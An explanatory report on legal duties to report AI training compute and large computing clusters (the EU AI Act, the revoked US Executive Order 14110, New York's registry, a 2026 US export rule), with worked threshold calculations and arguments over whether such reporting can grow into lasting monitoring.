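# AI compute reporting duties and registries, and whether they can grow into lasting monitoring

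## What compute reporting is and what a monitoring system would need from it

Compute reporting means telling public authorities, under a legal duty, about the computing power ("compute") behind very large artificial intelligence (AI) models. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 imposed such duties on American companies, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Other duties come from the European Union, which requires developers to notify the European Commission of models above a certain size; New York State, which has opened a registration portal for the largest developers; and the US Commerce Department, which issued a rule in November 2026 on foreign customers who use American chips remotely.

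Each of these measures gives some authority a partial view, usually based on what a company reports about itself. Monitoring would require continuing knowledge of where large-scale AI computing happens and what companies use it for, with some way of checking what they declare. Researchers disagree about whether governments should start building towards that now, and it is far from clear that the existing measures will last long enough to be combined.

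### Why governments look at computing power

A model learns by passing data through a network of adjustable numbers and correcting those numbers, over and over. Each correction costs arithmetic. One arithmetic operation on numbers is a FLOP (floating-point operation), and the total over a whole training run is the model's training compute. Roughly:

training compute = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of training

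A computing cluster is a large group of AI chips connected by a network fast enough for them to work on one training run. A cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each capable of about 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 7 × 10^25 operations in 100 days at 40 percent of peak. That is around the size at which legal duties begin. Someone who knows the number and type of chips and the dates of use can therefore put an upper limit on the training compute without seeing any code.

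A cluster like that is also hard to hide. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) calculated that 20,000 H100s draw more than 25 megawatts, not counting networking, storage and cooling. The data centres that house such machines can cover several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power allocation. The paper cites an estimate that only about 140 data centres exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023. Whoever holds the chips can stop others from using them, and few firms make such chips. In 2020 the Taiwanese company TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract manufacturing market for the most advanced chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines TSMC depends on.

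Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compares the AI chip supply chain with the nuclear one. Between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide make each of the dual-use goods that nuclear exporters control, whereas many steps in making AI chips have one to three. Governments can't control data and algorithms through a few suppliers, since anyone can copy them at almost no cost once they are public. The same is true of a finished model, because a copy may run on a few dozen chips. Belfield also favors compute because developers know approximately how much they will use before training starts, whereas governments often learn what a model can do only after training or even release.

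The link between computing power and danger is weak, though. Some specialised models may be dangerous at small scale, better algorithms achieve the same ability with fewer operations, and developers may learn to spread one training run over many sites. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less useful if performance stopped rising with scale or if distributed training advanced significantly. Knowing the location of hardware also reveals little about its use. Most large data centres host general-purpose hardware, and Amazon's cloud division has estimated that 90 percent of its workload was inference, the running of finished models.

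### What a duty can make visible, and in what form

Suppose a developer rents that 20,000-chip cluster from a cloud provider and trains a model on it for 100 days. A reporting duty can attach to the developer, the training run, the cluster, or the provider's customer. All four are part of the same event here, but a government can easily learn of one and miss the rest.

New York requires large AI developers to register. According to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026), the state's portal opened on 10 November 2026 and these developers have until 1 January 2027 to enrol. Executive Order 14110 instead required companies to notify the federal government of ongoing or planned training runs above a threshold. Before the order, as Sastry and colleagues note, the federal government typically learned of a new model when its developer announced it. The order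 also required owners of computing clusters to report the clusters' existence, location and total computing power.

Regulators usually reach cloud customers through a know-your-customer (KYC) rule, which requires the provider to establish and record who its customers are. The November 2026 rule includes a requirement of this kind. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains that suppliers of advanced chips must ask whether the customers of certain foreign data centres are Chinese or belong to other listed countries. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the purpose as stopping the circumvention of export restrictions. The bureau (BIS), which runs export controls within the Commerce Department, therefore needs customers'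 identities to decide who must have a licence, which is a narrower aim than learning who trains which models.

An authority that knows only where a cluster is and who owns it doesn't know who is using it, which is often what matters, because most AI development happens on rented chips. If it knows only the developer, it can't tell when or where the next training run will take place. Know-your-customer (KYC) rules miss companies that train on their own machines, as Google and Meta can. Governments have tended to start with rules on models and leave hardware for later. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025 and found that three had model registration (China, the European Union and South Korea) and none fully required developers to document their computing resources.

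Duties also differ in form, which affects how quickly the information becomes outdated. In a one-off survey, an authority sends out a questionnaire, and the answers describe a single date. BIS has long surveyed industries this way. Because AI clusters grow every few months, a survey of the field provides a useful first overview but little more.

A notification follows an event, such as the start of a training run or an accident. It brings fresh information, but an authority that receives no notice cannot tell whether nothing happened or somebody failed to file. Standing registration helps because companies enter themselves on a registry, a list that the authority keeps and updates, so the authority knows which companies should be reporting. New York combines the two, with registration for large developers and a 72-hour deadline for reporting serious safety incidents.

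### What monitoring would need

A monitoring system built on top of such duties would need at least five things:

1. a complete list of large computing sites and of the holders of large stocks of AI chips;
2. declarations of large training runs, with their size, place and dates;
3. the identities of customers who rent computing power on that scale;
4. a means of checking all this against evidence that the filer does not control, which is what verification means here;
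5. an office that receives the filings, keeps them secure and can compare one year's with the next.

Self-reports supply the declarations directly, and they supply customer identities if the duty falls on the cloud provider. They cannot guarantee a complete list of sites, because an operator who wants to hide a site will not report it, and better forms or bigger fines cannot fully fix that. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also separates known sites from hidden ones. Under its scheme, states must verify that declared uses of computing power comply with the rules, that operators have accounted for the use of every known data centre, and that nobody has hidden data centres or large scattered collections of chips. Filings give an inspector something to test for declared uses and known sites, but no information about hidden sites.

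One remedy is a chip registry, described by Sastry and colleagues, in which producers, sellers and resellers report each transfer, so that the authority does not depend on the final holder to come forward. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, says that intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are. If so, the hard part of completing the list is finding mid-sized clusters, which are big enough to matter but small enough to overlook.

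Verification is currently the weakest part of compute reporting. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviewed reporting arrangements in the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom and found that all of them relied on self-reported figures. None had an independent technical way to confirm that reported training compute was accurate or that a company had disclosed every relevant run. Researchers are still developing tools for these checks. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), for example, tested its tools on simulated electricity data.

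Cloud providers could supply a modest check much sooner. They already record chip-hours for billing, so an authority could compare a provider's records of a customer's use with what the customer reports. The two accounts may not be fully independent, however. Sastry and colleagues observed in 2024 that most major developers were either subsidiaries of the three dominant cloud companies or had computing partnerships with them.

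The record-keeping office is the least technical item and perhaps the easiest to neglect. New York has named the Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT), which is part of the state's Department of Financial Services, according to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. Self-reports cannot create or fund such an office. Good records also create a security risk. Sastry and colleagues warn that an agency holding every developer's computing plans would be an exceptionally attractive target for commercial and state espionage, and that even staff moving between the regulator and competing firms could carry secrets.

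### Whether to build early

Casper and colleagues make the most general case for not waiting. They distinguish substantive rules, which govern what developers may do with their systems, from process rules such as registration, which govern how developers go about it. Poor knowledge of the risks can justify postponing a ban, but they argue that it is a reason to require registration, because registration produces some of the missing knowledge. If a compute threshold catches the wrong company, that company does some unnecessary paperwork, a burden they consider practically negligible next to the risks.

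Belfield argues that the reporting duties in force when he wrote, in September 2024, could each be extended in small steps. Advance notice of a training run would become a risk assessment and eventually, perhaps, an approval. Reports of large data centres would become regular usage reports, then audits, then inspections. The nuclear regime took decades to build, and he expects existing structures to create pressure to close loopholes and harmonise standards. The American duties he was extending were gone within five months. Their loss does not refute his account of how institutions grow, but his argument depends on the first steps staying in place.

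Both positions rest on a point Sastry and colleagues make about enforcement: a state can punish a violation only if it knows one occurred. Stricter proposals depend on this even more. The draft treaty would move nearly all AI chips into declared facilities where inspectors could confirm their presence and activity, and no government could start on that without knowing who holds the chips. Monitoring instruments also have long lead times. Ansari cites an estimate that meters built into AI chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and four more years to spread widely enough. The concentration of chip manufacturing that makes such meters practical may not last much longer than that. Baker and colleagues likewise want pilots and deliberate attempts to defeat the tools now, so that states have tested options when they negotiate. These last two arguments favour early engineering, but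 a government could accept both without registering any company.

People on the other side want stronger evidence before governments commit themselves. Casper and colleagues, who disagree with them, name several. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject policy based on speculative estimates of future risk. Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz would keep to existing regulation until researchers understand what risks AI adds to those of ordinary computer systems. Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors ask for a high standard of evidence before any "highly committal" policy. Some of this group do not oppose reporting duties, however. Bommasani and his co-authors call for a registry, though without giving regulators a specific role in it.

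The most direct objection to early reporting is that it may fix a bad measure in law, and several works sympathetic to compute-based rules make points that support this objection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) points out that most risks vary continuously, while a threshold is set at a single value. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which advocates a worldwide mechanism for pausing AI development, accepts that technical progress would soon make any fixed threshold outdated. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) projects that 165 models will exceed the European Union's threshold by the end of 2028, enough to strain an office whose founders planned for a handful. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), which defends the method, lists the information regulators need as an open question.

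How much harm a poor measure does depends on the duties it triggers. If crossing a threshold only means filling in a form, Casper and colleagues are probably right that mistakes do little harm. In New York, companies that must register must also publish safety frameworks and submit quarterly risk summaries, and Infobae reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. A badly placed threshold does more harm there, and more people gain an interest in where it stays. The office's records remain useful after a threshold moves if they cover chips, locations and operations, rather than only noting that a model was over the threshold in 2026.

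Critics also worry that reporting will lead to stricter rules. Casper and colleagues answer that this would happen only if the information persuaded policymakers to adopt them. That is a reasonable answer, but Belfield proposes moving from notification to approval, which is roughly what the critics fear. Someone who opposes licences for training runs therefore has a coherent reason to oppose the registry too, even if it costs little.

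The parts of a reporting system can survive or fail separately. A reporting law can stay in force while nobody reads the filings. An office can keep its staff but lose the legal power to demand anything, or keep its archive after a change of definition has made the old entries impossible to compare with the new ones. Companies may go on recording their training compute after a duty ends, because their billing or another jurisdiction requires it. Both camps treat it as obvious when a government has infrastructure, but whether a reporting system counts as lasting depends on which of these has to survive: the law, the staffed office, the usable records or the companies' habit of recording compute.

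## Deciding whether a training run or cluster must be reported

To obey a reporting duty, a company must be able to tell, ideally before training starts, whether it is above the threshold. For a model, that means estimating training compute. In its guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) accepts any method that the developer judges accurate to within 30 percent, and describes one method that starts from the chips and another that starts from the model.

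### Two estimates of the same run

The hardware-based estimate of training compute (C) is the multiplication already given, in symbols:

C = N × L × H × U

with N for the number of chips, L for their running time in seconds, H for the peak speed of one chip and U for utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve. Utilisation stays well below 100 percent because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another.

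The architecture-based estimate, for a "dense" language model that uses all its parameters on every piece of text, is

C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and D is the number of training tokens, the word fragments the model processes during training. A token counts again each time the model sees it. The 6 comes from the two halves of a training step. When the model makes a prediction, in the forward pass, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, which makes two operations. Working back through the network to find out how to correct each parameter, in the backward pass, costs about twice as much, so four more.

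Suppose a developer runs 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 60 days at 40 percent utilisation. Each chip has a peak of about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and 60 days is 5,184,000 seconds:

100,000 × 5,184,000 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 2.05 × 10^26 FLOP

A dense model with one trillion parameters needs about the same to train on 34 trillion tokens:

6 × (1 × 10^12) × (34 × 10^12) = 2.04 × 10^26 FLOP

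The two results agree because the example's numbers were chosen to match. In a real filing, the number of chips, their type and the dates should be easy to establish, but utilisation is uncertain. At 30 percent utilisation, the same chips and dates give 1.5 × 10^26. At 50 percent, which the Commission assumes in its worked examples, they give 2.6 × 10^26. A regulator who receives both sets of figures can divide one by the other to find the implied utilisation. If it is 5 percent or 90 percent, somebody has probably made a mistake or left something out.

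Both formulas can overstate training compute. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters on each token, so putting the full parameter count into the second formula would give a figure several times too high. The hardware estimate can be too high because developers often save memory by discarding intermediate results and calculating them again later. The Commission lets them leave out this repeated work, which can amount to a whole extra forward pass, or a third on top of the six operations.

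Parameter counts alone are a poor guide to training compute. The Commission lists one model with 3.8 billion parameters that took 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and another with only 600 million that took 1.3 × 10^23 because its developer trained it on eleven times as many tokens. The 30 percent margin also matters close to a threshold, because a developer who estimates 8 × 10^24 FLOP in good faith may have used 1.04 × 10^25, which is over the European Union's line for its most closely regulated models.

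### Where the lines are

The example cluster performs about 4 × 10^19 useful operations a second. It passes 10^23 FLOP after 42 minutes, 10^25 towards the end of the third day and 10^26 after about 29 days. Each of these three totals has been used as a compute threshold in a law or rule.

| Rule | What it measures | Threshold | The example |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023, revoked 2025) | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations; 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data | Over after about 29 days |
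| Same order | Peak speed of a computing cluster | 10^20 operations a second | 9.9 × 10^19 at 16 bits, about 2 × 10^20 at 8 bits |
| European Union, general-purpose model with systemic risk (presumption) | Cumulative training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Over on the third day |
| European Union, general-purpose model (indicative criterion) | Training compute and type of output | More than 10^23 FLOP | Over within the first hour |
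| US state laws on frontier developers | Training compute | More than 10^26 operations | Over after about 29 days |
| US export rule of November 2026 | Computing power that certain foreign customers can use | More than 12,000,000 TPP, about 760 H100s | About 130 times the threshold |

The developer in the example could not wait until the 29th day to find out, because the Commission expects an estimate before the main training run begins. The American rules drafted under the 2023 order also covered planned runs.

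For models above the 10^23 FLOP threshold, the Commission also asks whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text, so a system that only transcribes speech or plays chess stays outside the category even at 10^24 FLOP. The Commission first suggested a threshold of 10^22 in a working paper, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the two versions. It raised the threshold because the models it had found below 10^23 came from universities and non-profit research groups, which it did not think the law should cover.

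The American definitions relied more heavily on the compute threshold. The fullest version is in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), a proposed rule to carry out the order. The rule would have required companies to report any AI training run above 10^26 operations, and the Bureau would have asked what the model could do only after receiving that report. Under that wording, the developer of a weather model trained with that much compute would also have had to report, although the order was concerned with "dual-use" models that might threaten security or public safety.

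### Counting a cluster's speed

A cluster threshold applies to the hardware's peak capacity, so utilisation doesn't affect the calculation. The example cluster has 100,000 chips, each capable of 989 trillion operations a second. Its peak is therefore 9.89 × 10^19 operations a second, about 1 percent below the order's threshold. Adding 1,200 chips would put it above the threshold.

That answer assumes 16-bit precision, meaning that the chip stores each number in 16 binary digits. Shorter numbers are less exact but faster to process, and an H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations a second. At 8-bit precision, the same cluster reaches almost 2 × 10^20, and about 50,500 chips would be enough to reach the threshold. The threshold did not specify a precision, so whether the owner of 60,000 H100s had to report them depended on which precision was used.

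BIS's draft did not specify a precision either. It referred to the cluster's theoretical maximum in "integer or floating-point operations" for AI training, without sparsity. "Maximum" suggests the fastest format available, while "for AI training" seems to exclude formats too coarse to train with. Since some developers train in 8-bit formats, the example cluster probably exceeded the threshold, but a company could have argued the opposite in good faith.

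The draft did remove two other ambiguities that could each change the result by a factor of two. Chips usually do a multiplication and an addition as one step, and BIS counted that as two operations. The phrase "without sparsity" excludes the doubled speeds that manufacturers advertise for networks in which a set share of the parameters are zero. The order had required a cluster's network links to exceed 100 gigabits a second, as Ansari notes, and BIS proposed raising that threshold to 300. Two machines could belong to the same cluster without a direct link if a chain of fast connections joined them through other machines.

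The Commission has decided that every operation counts equally towards a training run's total compute, whatever its numerical precision. An 8-bit run of the example model would still take 2 × 10^26 FLOP, but in about half the time at equal utilisation. A company that trained at 8 bits but used the 16-bit peak in the hardware formula would report half the true figure, an error well outside the 30 percent margin.

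The export rule of November 2026 uses a unit that mostly avoids this problem. Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the bit length of the operation. An H100 has almost the same TPP at 16 bits (989 × 16 = 15,824) as at 8 bits (1,979 × 8 = 15,832), because its speed doubles when the bit length halves. According to National Law Review (2026), the rule requires suppliers to have a licence once they know that advanced chips are going to a data centre that gives companies headquartered in China or other listed countries access to more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. That is about 758 H100s, or half as many chips with twice the TPP.

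An installation of 760 H100s is very small by the standards of the other thresholds. At 40 percent utilisation, it would need about four days to reach 10^23 FLOP, just over a year to reach 10^25 and more than ten years to reach 10^26. The rule adds together data centres that share computing resources or workloads. Developers can spread one piece of work over several sites, and a threshold applied to each building separately would miss some of it.

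### Which computing belongs to the model

Developers no longer train a model in one continuous run. They begin with pre-training, a long stage on an enormous body of text. They then fine-tune the model on smaller, more selective data and usually also apply reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and a score for each attempt determines how its parameters change. The Commission adds together the compute used in all these stages. It treats everything the original developer does to the model after pre-training starts as part of the same model's lifecycle, so a model can be under 10^25 FLOP at release and exceed that threshold a year later.

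BIS's draft was less clear. It defined training broadly enough to include fine-tuning and reinforcement learning from human feedback, but set its threshold for a single "training run". If a company spent 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 5 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning, only the total would exceed 10^26, and the draft contained no instruction to add them. California's frontier AI law of 2025 does require adding later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer.

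The simple formula of 6 operations per parameter per token is also less useful for reinforcement learning. Much of the compute goes to generating attempts, which requires only forward passes and so takes about 2 operations per parameter per token. If the trillion-parameter model generated 10 trillion tokens of attempts, this alone would take 2 × 10^25 FLOP, twice the European threshold. The Commission's general rule is that developers should count all compute that contributes to the model's capabilities, which would include generating the attempts. They may leave out the compute used to train a separate reward model to score them.

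The same general rule applies to synthetic data, training material that another model has generated. If a developer generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10, the Commission wants it to count the compute used to generate all 100. The Commission makes an exception for synthetic data that anyone can download, because developers may be unable to distinguish it from other public text. Compute used for safety tests does not count, and neither does compute used for failed experiments that taught the researchers something but produced nothing that went into the model.

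These rules produce odd results for distillation, in which developers train a small "student" model on the output of a larger "parent". A student with 100 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is under the reporting threshold. If its developer privately used a trillion-parameter parent to generate all of that text, the generation adds 2 × 10^25 FLOP and puts the student over the threshold. If the same text was already public, the student's total stays at 6 × 10^24, even though the resulting model would be the same. Neither total includes the 2 × 10^26 FLOP used to train the parent, which is where much of the student's ability comes from.

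When a company modifies another company's model, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. If it did, the modifying company normally becomes responsible for the modified version as a provider in its own right. Such cases should be exceptional, according to the Commission's *General FAQ*. For the example model, a third is 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, or 20 days on the whole cluster. But a company that does not know the original figure and cannot estimate it must use a third of the legal threshold instead. For a model with systemic risk, that is 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP, which is less than a day on the same cluster and a twentieth of the limit for a company that knows the original figure. Developers who publish their training compute therefore help companies that modify their models avoid this lower limit.

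None of the model thresholds counts the compute used to run the finished model. If users drew one trillion tokens a day from the example model, running it would take 2 × 10^24 FLOP a day and exceed its training compute in a little over three months. Ordinary use does not make a model more capable, but developers can get better answers by letting it reason for longer or by picking the best of many attempts. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) suggests that an ability which takes 10^26 FLOP of training when the model answers in one pass might take only 10^24 if the developer uses enough compute when running the model. These figures are illustrative, not measured. If they are even roughly right, a model's training compute could fall from above the highest threshold in the table to well below 10^25 FLOP without making the model less useful to someone who could pay to run it.

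Hardware thresholds cope better with computing used to run models rather than train them. A cluster fast enough to train a large model meets the 2023 order's threshold even if it is used to answer customers' questions. The export rule covers access to computing power for almost any purpose, so BIS had to write in an exclusion for commercial recommender systems, which choose what to show users next. A registry of clusters would therefore still cover some of this growing part of AI computing, which a registry of models would miss.

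### Do the thresholds pick out the right models?

The computer scientist Sara Hooker made the best-known case against compute thresholds in 2024. In Ansari's summary, she argues that the relationship between training compute and risk is unstable and can change direction, and that thresholds ignore improvements developers can make to a model after training. Pistillo and Villalobos identify four ways to build a highly capable model while staying under a threshold: fine-tuning a smaller existing model, reusing parts of other models, expanding a small model into a larger one, and using large amounts of compute when running the model.

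Under the European counting rules, a developer who merges existing models, or starts a new one from an old one's parameters, must add the computing that went into the old parameters. This covers much of the reuse and expansion of models, at least where the developer knows or can estimate the earlier figure. It does not cover computing used when a model is run, which requires no additional training.

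Another complaint is that a fixed threshold becomes outdated as training compute grows. Ansari, in his review of hardware mechanisms, cites growth in frontier training compute equivalent to a doubling about every six months. At that rate, the largest runs become ten times larger in around 20 months, while the threshold stays at 10^25. The Commission can change the figure, but the law has no formula for updating it automatically. Erben and colleagues, who defend the European approach, have recommended raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it periodically. The threshold is under review, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*.

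Heim and Koessler argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute should serve only as a first filter. It is easy to estimate and known early, so regulators can use it to identify models that deserve a closer look. Tests of what those models can do should then determine which safeguards they need. Ansari criticizes governance based on training compute alone but accepts thresholds as a preliminary screen. The Commission also calls compute an "imperfect proxy" and lets a company argue that a model over 10^25 FLOP should be left out of the stricter category.

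A reporting threshold's usefulness depends partly on how many companies and models exceed it. When BIS published its draft in September 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, and that 10^26 operations was more than all or virtually all models in use had needed for training. More models already exceeded the lower European threshold. Meta's Llama 3 405B, which anyone could download from July 2024, took about 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train, according to an estimate by the Austrian regulator RTR reported in Digital Magazin's *GPAI Sicherheitsstandards*. The parameter formula gives the same result with the 15.6 trillion training tokens Meta disclosed.

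*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a 2025 study, projected that 165 models would exceed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, with a 90 percent interval of 103 to 306. For 10^26, the interval was 45 to 148. These projections extrapolate from past growth, and their wide ranges make them hard to plan around. The 10^23 threshold must cover far more models than either, since 300 H100s can reach it in about ten days. The study also considered a moving threshold, set at a tenth of the largest training run so far, and projected that it would cover a fairly steady 14 to 16 new models a year.

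The critics are right that a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated. European law reserves its strictest category for models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, and a threshold that 165 models exceed no longer singles those out. More and more companies will exceed it but have a reasonable argument that their models do not meet the definition, and the Commission will have to review each argument. Heim and Koessler's filter still works, but only if the capacity for second-stage review grows with the number of models the first stage catches.

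Counting models above 10^25 FLOP can't settle Hooker's more basic objection, because the count doesn't show how many dangerous models lie below that line. A registry limited to models above the line won't show this either, so to find out, an authority would have to test a sample of smaller models as well. Her objection has less force insofar as the aim is to know where large-scale computing happens, because the authority is then interested in the amount of computing itself, rather than using it as a stand-in for danger.

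Raising the European threshold to 10^26 would reduce the work of the office that handles the filings, but new models between the old and new thresholds would drop out of its records, and its data would no longer be comparable from year to year. To update an outdated threshold without these losses, a government could keep a low, fixed threshold for a short report and move only the one that triggers the expensive duties. The number of filings would still grow each year, but most would take minutes to read.

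## Imposing the duty by executive order: the United States since 2023

The United States had no federal statute on AI reporting in 2023, so President Biden relied on an older law. His Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, told the Commerce Department to use its power under the Defense Production Act of 1950 to send compulsory questionnaires to industry. Commerce sent its first demands in under three months. But the duty rested on a president's instruction, so a later president could withdraw it, and President Trump did so on his first day in office.

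### What the order demanded

In the text the White House (2023) issued, section 4.2(a) covered both developers and owners of large computing clusters. A company that was developing a "dual-use foundation model" (a large general-purpose model that could threaten security or public health), or had shown that it intended to, had to keep the government informed about:

- its current and planned training, and how it protected that training against intruders;
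- who owned and held the model's weights, the numbers that make up the finished model, and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm, and what the company had done in response.

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, had 270 days to write guidance for these tests. Until it did so, companies had to report the results of any tests they had run on four dangers: helping non-state actors obtain biological weapons, finding and exploiting software flaws, using software or tools to influence real or virtual events, and self-replication.

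Any company, individual or organisation that acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models. If the developer in the earlier example had rented its 100,000 chips, it would have reported the training run and the chips' owner would have reported the cluster. Officials could then have multiplied the cluster's computing power by the length of the run, taken from the developer's dates, to check whether the declared run was plausible. But Section 4.2(a) didn't require owners to name their customers, so officials would have had to work out for themselves which cluster each run used. A separate part of the order, under an emergency-powers law, dealt with foreign customers of cloud providers.

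### A power borrowed from industrial surveys

The Defense Production Act lets the president direct parts of American industry for national defence. The order relied on the act's information-gathering section, which the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) quoted when it set out its legal basis in 2024. The section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", require companies to keep records and submit reports, inspect their premises and take sworn testimony. Congress specified that this power covers studies of whether American industry can support the national defence. An earlier president had delegated the power to Commerce, which passed it on to BIS, and BIS already used it to survey whole sectors about their production, supply chains and finances.

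Under a separate law, a company can ignore a federal questionnaire without penalty unless the form carries a valid control number. BIS planned to use the one it already held for its industry surveys. Its draft rule relied on written answers. BIS never proposed using its power to inspect premises on AI companies, although inspections would have been useful for verification.

Critics thought the Act was the wrong law for the purpose. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre, pointed out that the order responded to concerns such as algorithmic discrimination and lost jobs, while its reporting section relied on a Cold War national defence law. Colin Grabow of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, argues more broadly in *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026) that presidents of both parties have stretched the meaning of national defence to turn a law for wartime mobilisation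 into a general tool of economic intervention. He is mainly concerned with subsidies, which are a heavier intervention than a reporting requirement, but if that meaning has no real limit, a president could use the Act to question any company about anything.

The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in the preamble to the 2024 draft, arguing that makers of military aircraft, tanks, satellites and cyber-defence software already use AI and will need the most capable models to stay competitive. In its view, the government therefore has to know how many American companies are building such models or own the hardware to do so, in case it needs to encourage more of them. The government also has to know whether the models are reliable enough for uses where an error could kill someone, and whether an enemy could disable or manipulate them. It added that the government must prepare the defence industry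 for adversaries who use the same models to develop weapons.

Congress itself has also done some of the stretching. The Congressional Research Service's *Evaluating the Defense Production Act* lists a broader definition of national defence among the changes legislators have made over the years. The definition now includes homeland security and critical infrastructure assistance to foreign nations as well as military production.

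The reply is most convincing for the parts of the order that concern computing power, because industrial surveys have always covered who makes a strategic product and how much capacity they have. It is harder to explain how a test for self-replication helps a missile manufacturer choose a supplier, although "homeland security" probably provides part of the justification. BIS also did too little to justify moving from studies of an industry to quarterly filings with no end date. An order limited to clusters and large training runs would therefore have been easier to justify under the Act, and it would have kept most of what a monitoring system needs.

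### From one survey to quarterly filings

The order gave Commerce 90 days to impose the duty. On the 88th day, 26 January 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing, or planning to develop, potential dual-use models. Because BIS chose the recipients, the survey could not reveal developers that BIS did not already know about. The description of the recipients also leaves out companies that owned a large cluster but built no models.

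Very little is public about the companies' answers. BIS later wrote that it had collected the information the order required. At least some companies had probably submitted complete answers, because BIS made arrangements for those that had. It did not name the respondents, say how many there were or report any findings. The Act forbids BIS to publish such answers unless the president decides that keeping them secret would harm the national defence.

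BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded its thresholds, a range that seems oddly wide given that the estimate came nearly eight months after the survey went out. BIS may have kept the range wide to protect the respondents, or it may not have settled how to calculate a cluster's speed. Outsiders can't tell from the estimate whether the survey had given the government a good picture of the industry.

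The proposed rule, which BIS published on 11 September 2024 with a month for comments, would have turned the survey into a standing system. It worked as follows:

1. Every quarter, by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July and 15 October, a company would email BIS about any training run or cluster above the thresholds, including anything it planned for the following six months.
2. BIS would reply with detailed questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer them.
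3. If the notice or the answers were incomplete, the company would have 14 days to resubmit. For follow-up questions that only sought clarification, it would have seven days.
4. A company that had filed once but had nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven consecutive quarters before it could stop writing.

For nearly two years after a company's last reportable activity, the confirmations would have helped officials tell whether it was inactive or had failed to file, because an inactive company would still have had to send an email. They would not have helped officials find companies that had never filed.

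The six-month look-ahead was probably the most valuable feature, because the government would have learned of training runs before they began. However, a developer could still plan and finish a run between notices. If the developer in the example had decided on 20 April to start its 60-day run on 1 May, the run would have ended on 30 June, two weeks before the next notice was due, and BIS might not have received detailed answers until mid-August. Few developers can assemble 100,000 chips at ten days' notice, so this gap was probably small in 2024. It would grow as faster clusters shortened the runs, and would be larger for companies that keep a large cluster permanently available.

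BIS's list of topics for its detailed questions included the order's three subjects for developers and added a fourth, covering anything else about a model's safety or reliability, or about activities that raised national security concerns. The list omitted a cluster's location and total computing power, which the order had expressly required owners to report. BIS could still have asked about them because the list was open-ended. But the fixed part of the rule required owners only to notify BIS of the clusters they had or planned to acquire, so whether the government learned where large clusters were and how much computing power they had would have depended on officials' follow-up questions.

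BIS's draft also changed the definition of a cluster. It raised the minimum network speed from 100 to 300 gigabits a second, which would have excluded some slower installations. It also dropped the order's condition that all the machines be in a single data centre, so two sites joined by fast enough fibre would have counted as one cluster. That second change could have mattered more than the higher speed as developers learn to train across several sites.

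The rule would have applied to American citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. An American company's cluster abroad could therefore fall under the duty, but a cluster owned by a subsidiary incorporated abroad apparently would not. The rule named universities and research centres as possible filers. BIS left models trained mainly on biological data to a separate survey.

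BIS estimated that reporting would take all respondents together 5,000 hours a year. If there were 15 of them, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time, which is trivial for a company with 100,000 AI chips. The risk of a leak was more serious. BIS called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on how to collect and store it, which it had evidently not yet decided.

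### What the revocation ended and what it left

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, a long list of rescissions, as the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* records. The revocation ended the instruction to collect reports. Some accounts credit Executive Order 14179 instead, but Trump signed that order three days later, on 23 January. It directed a review of the actions agencies had already taken under the revoked order.

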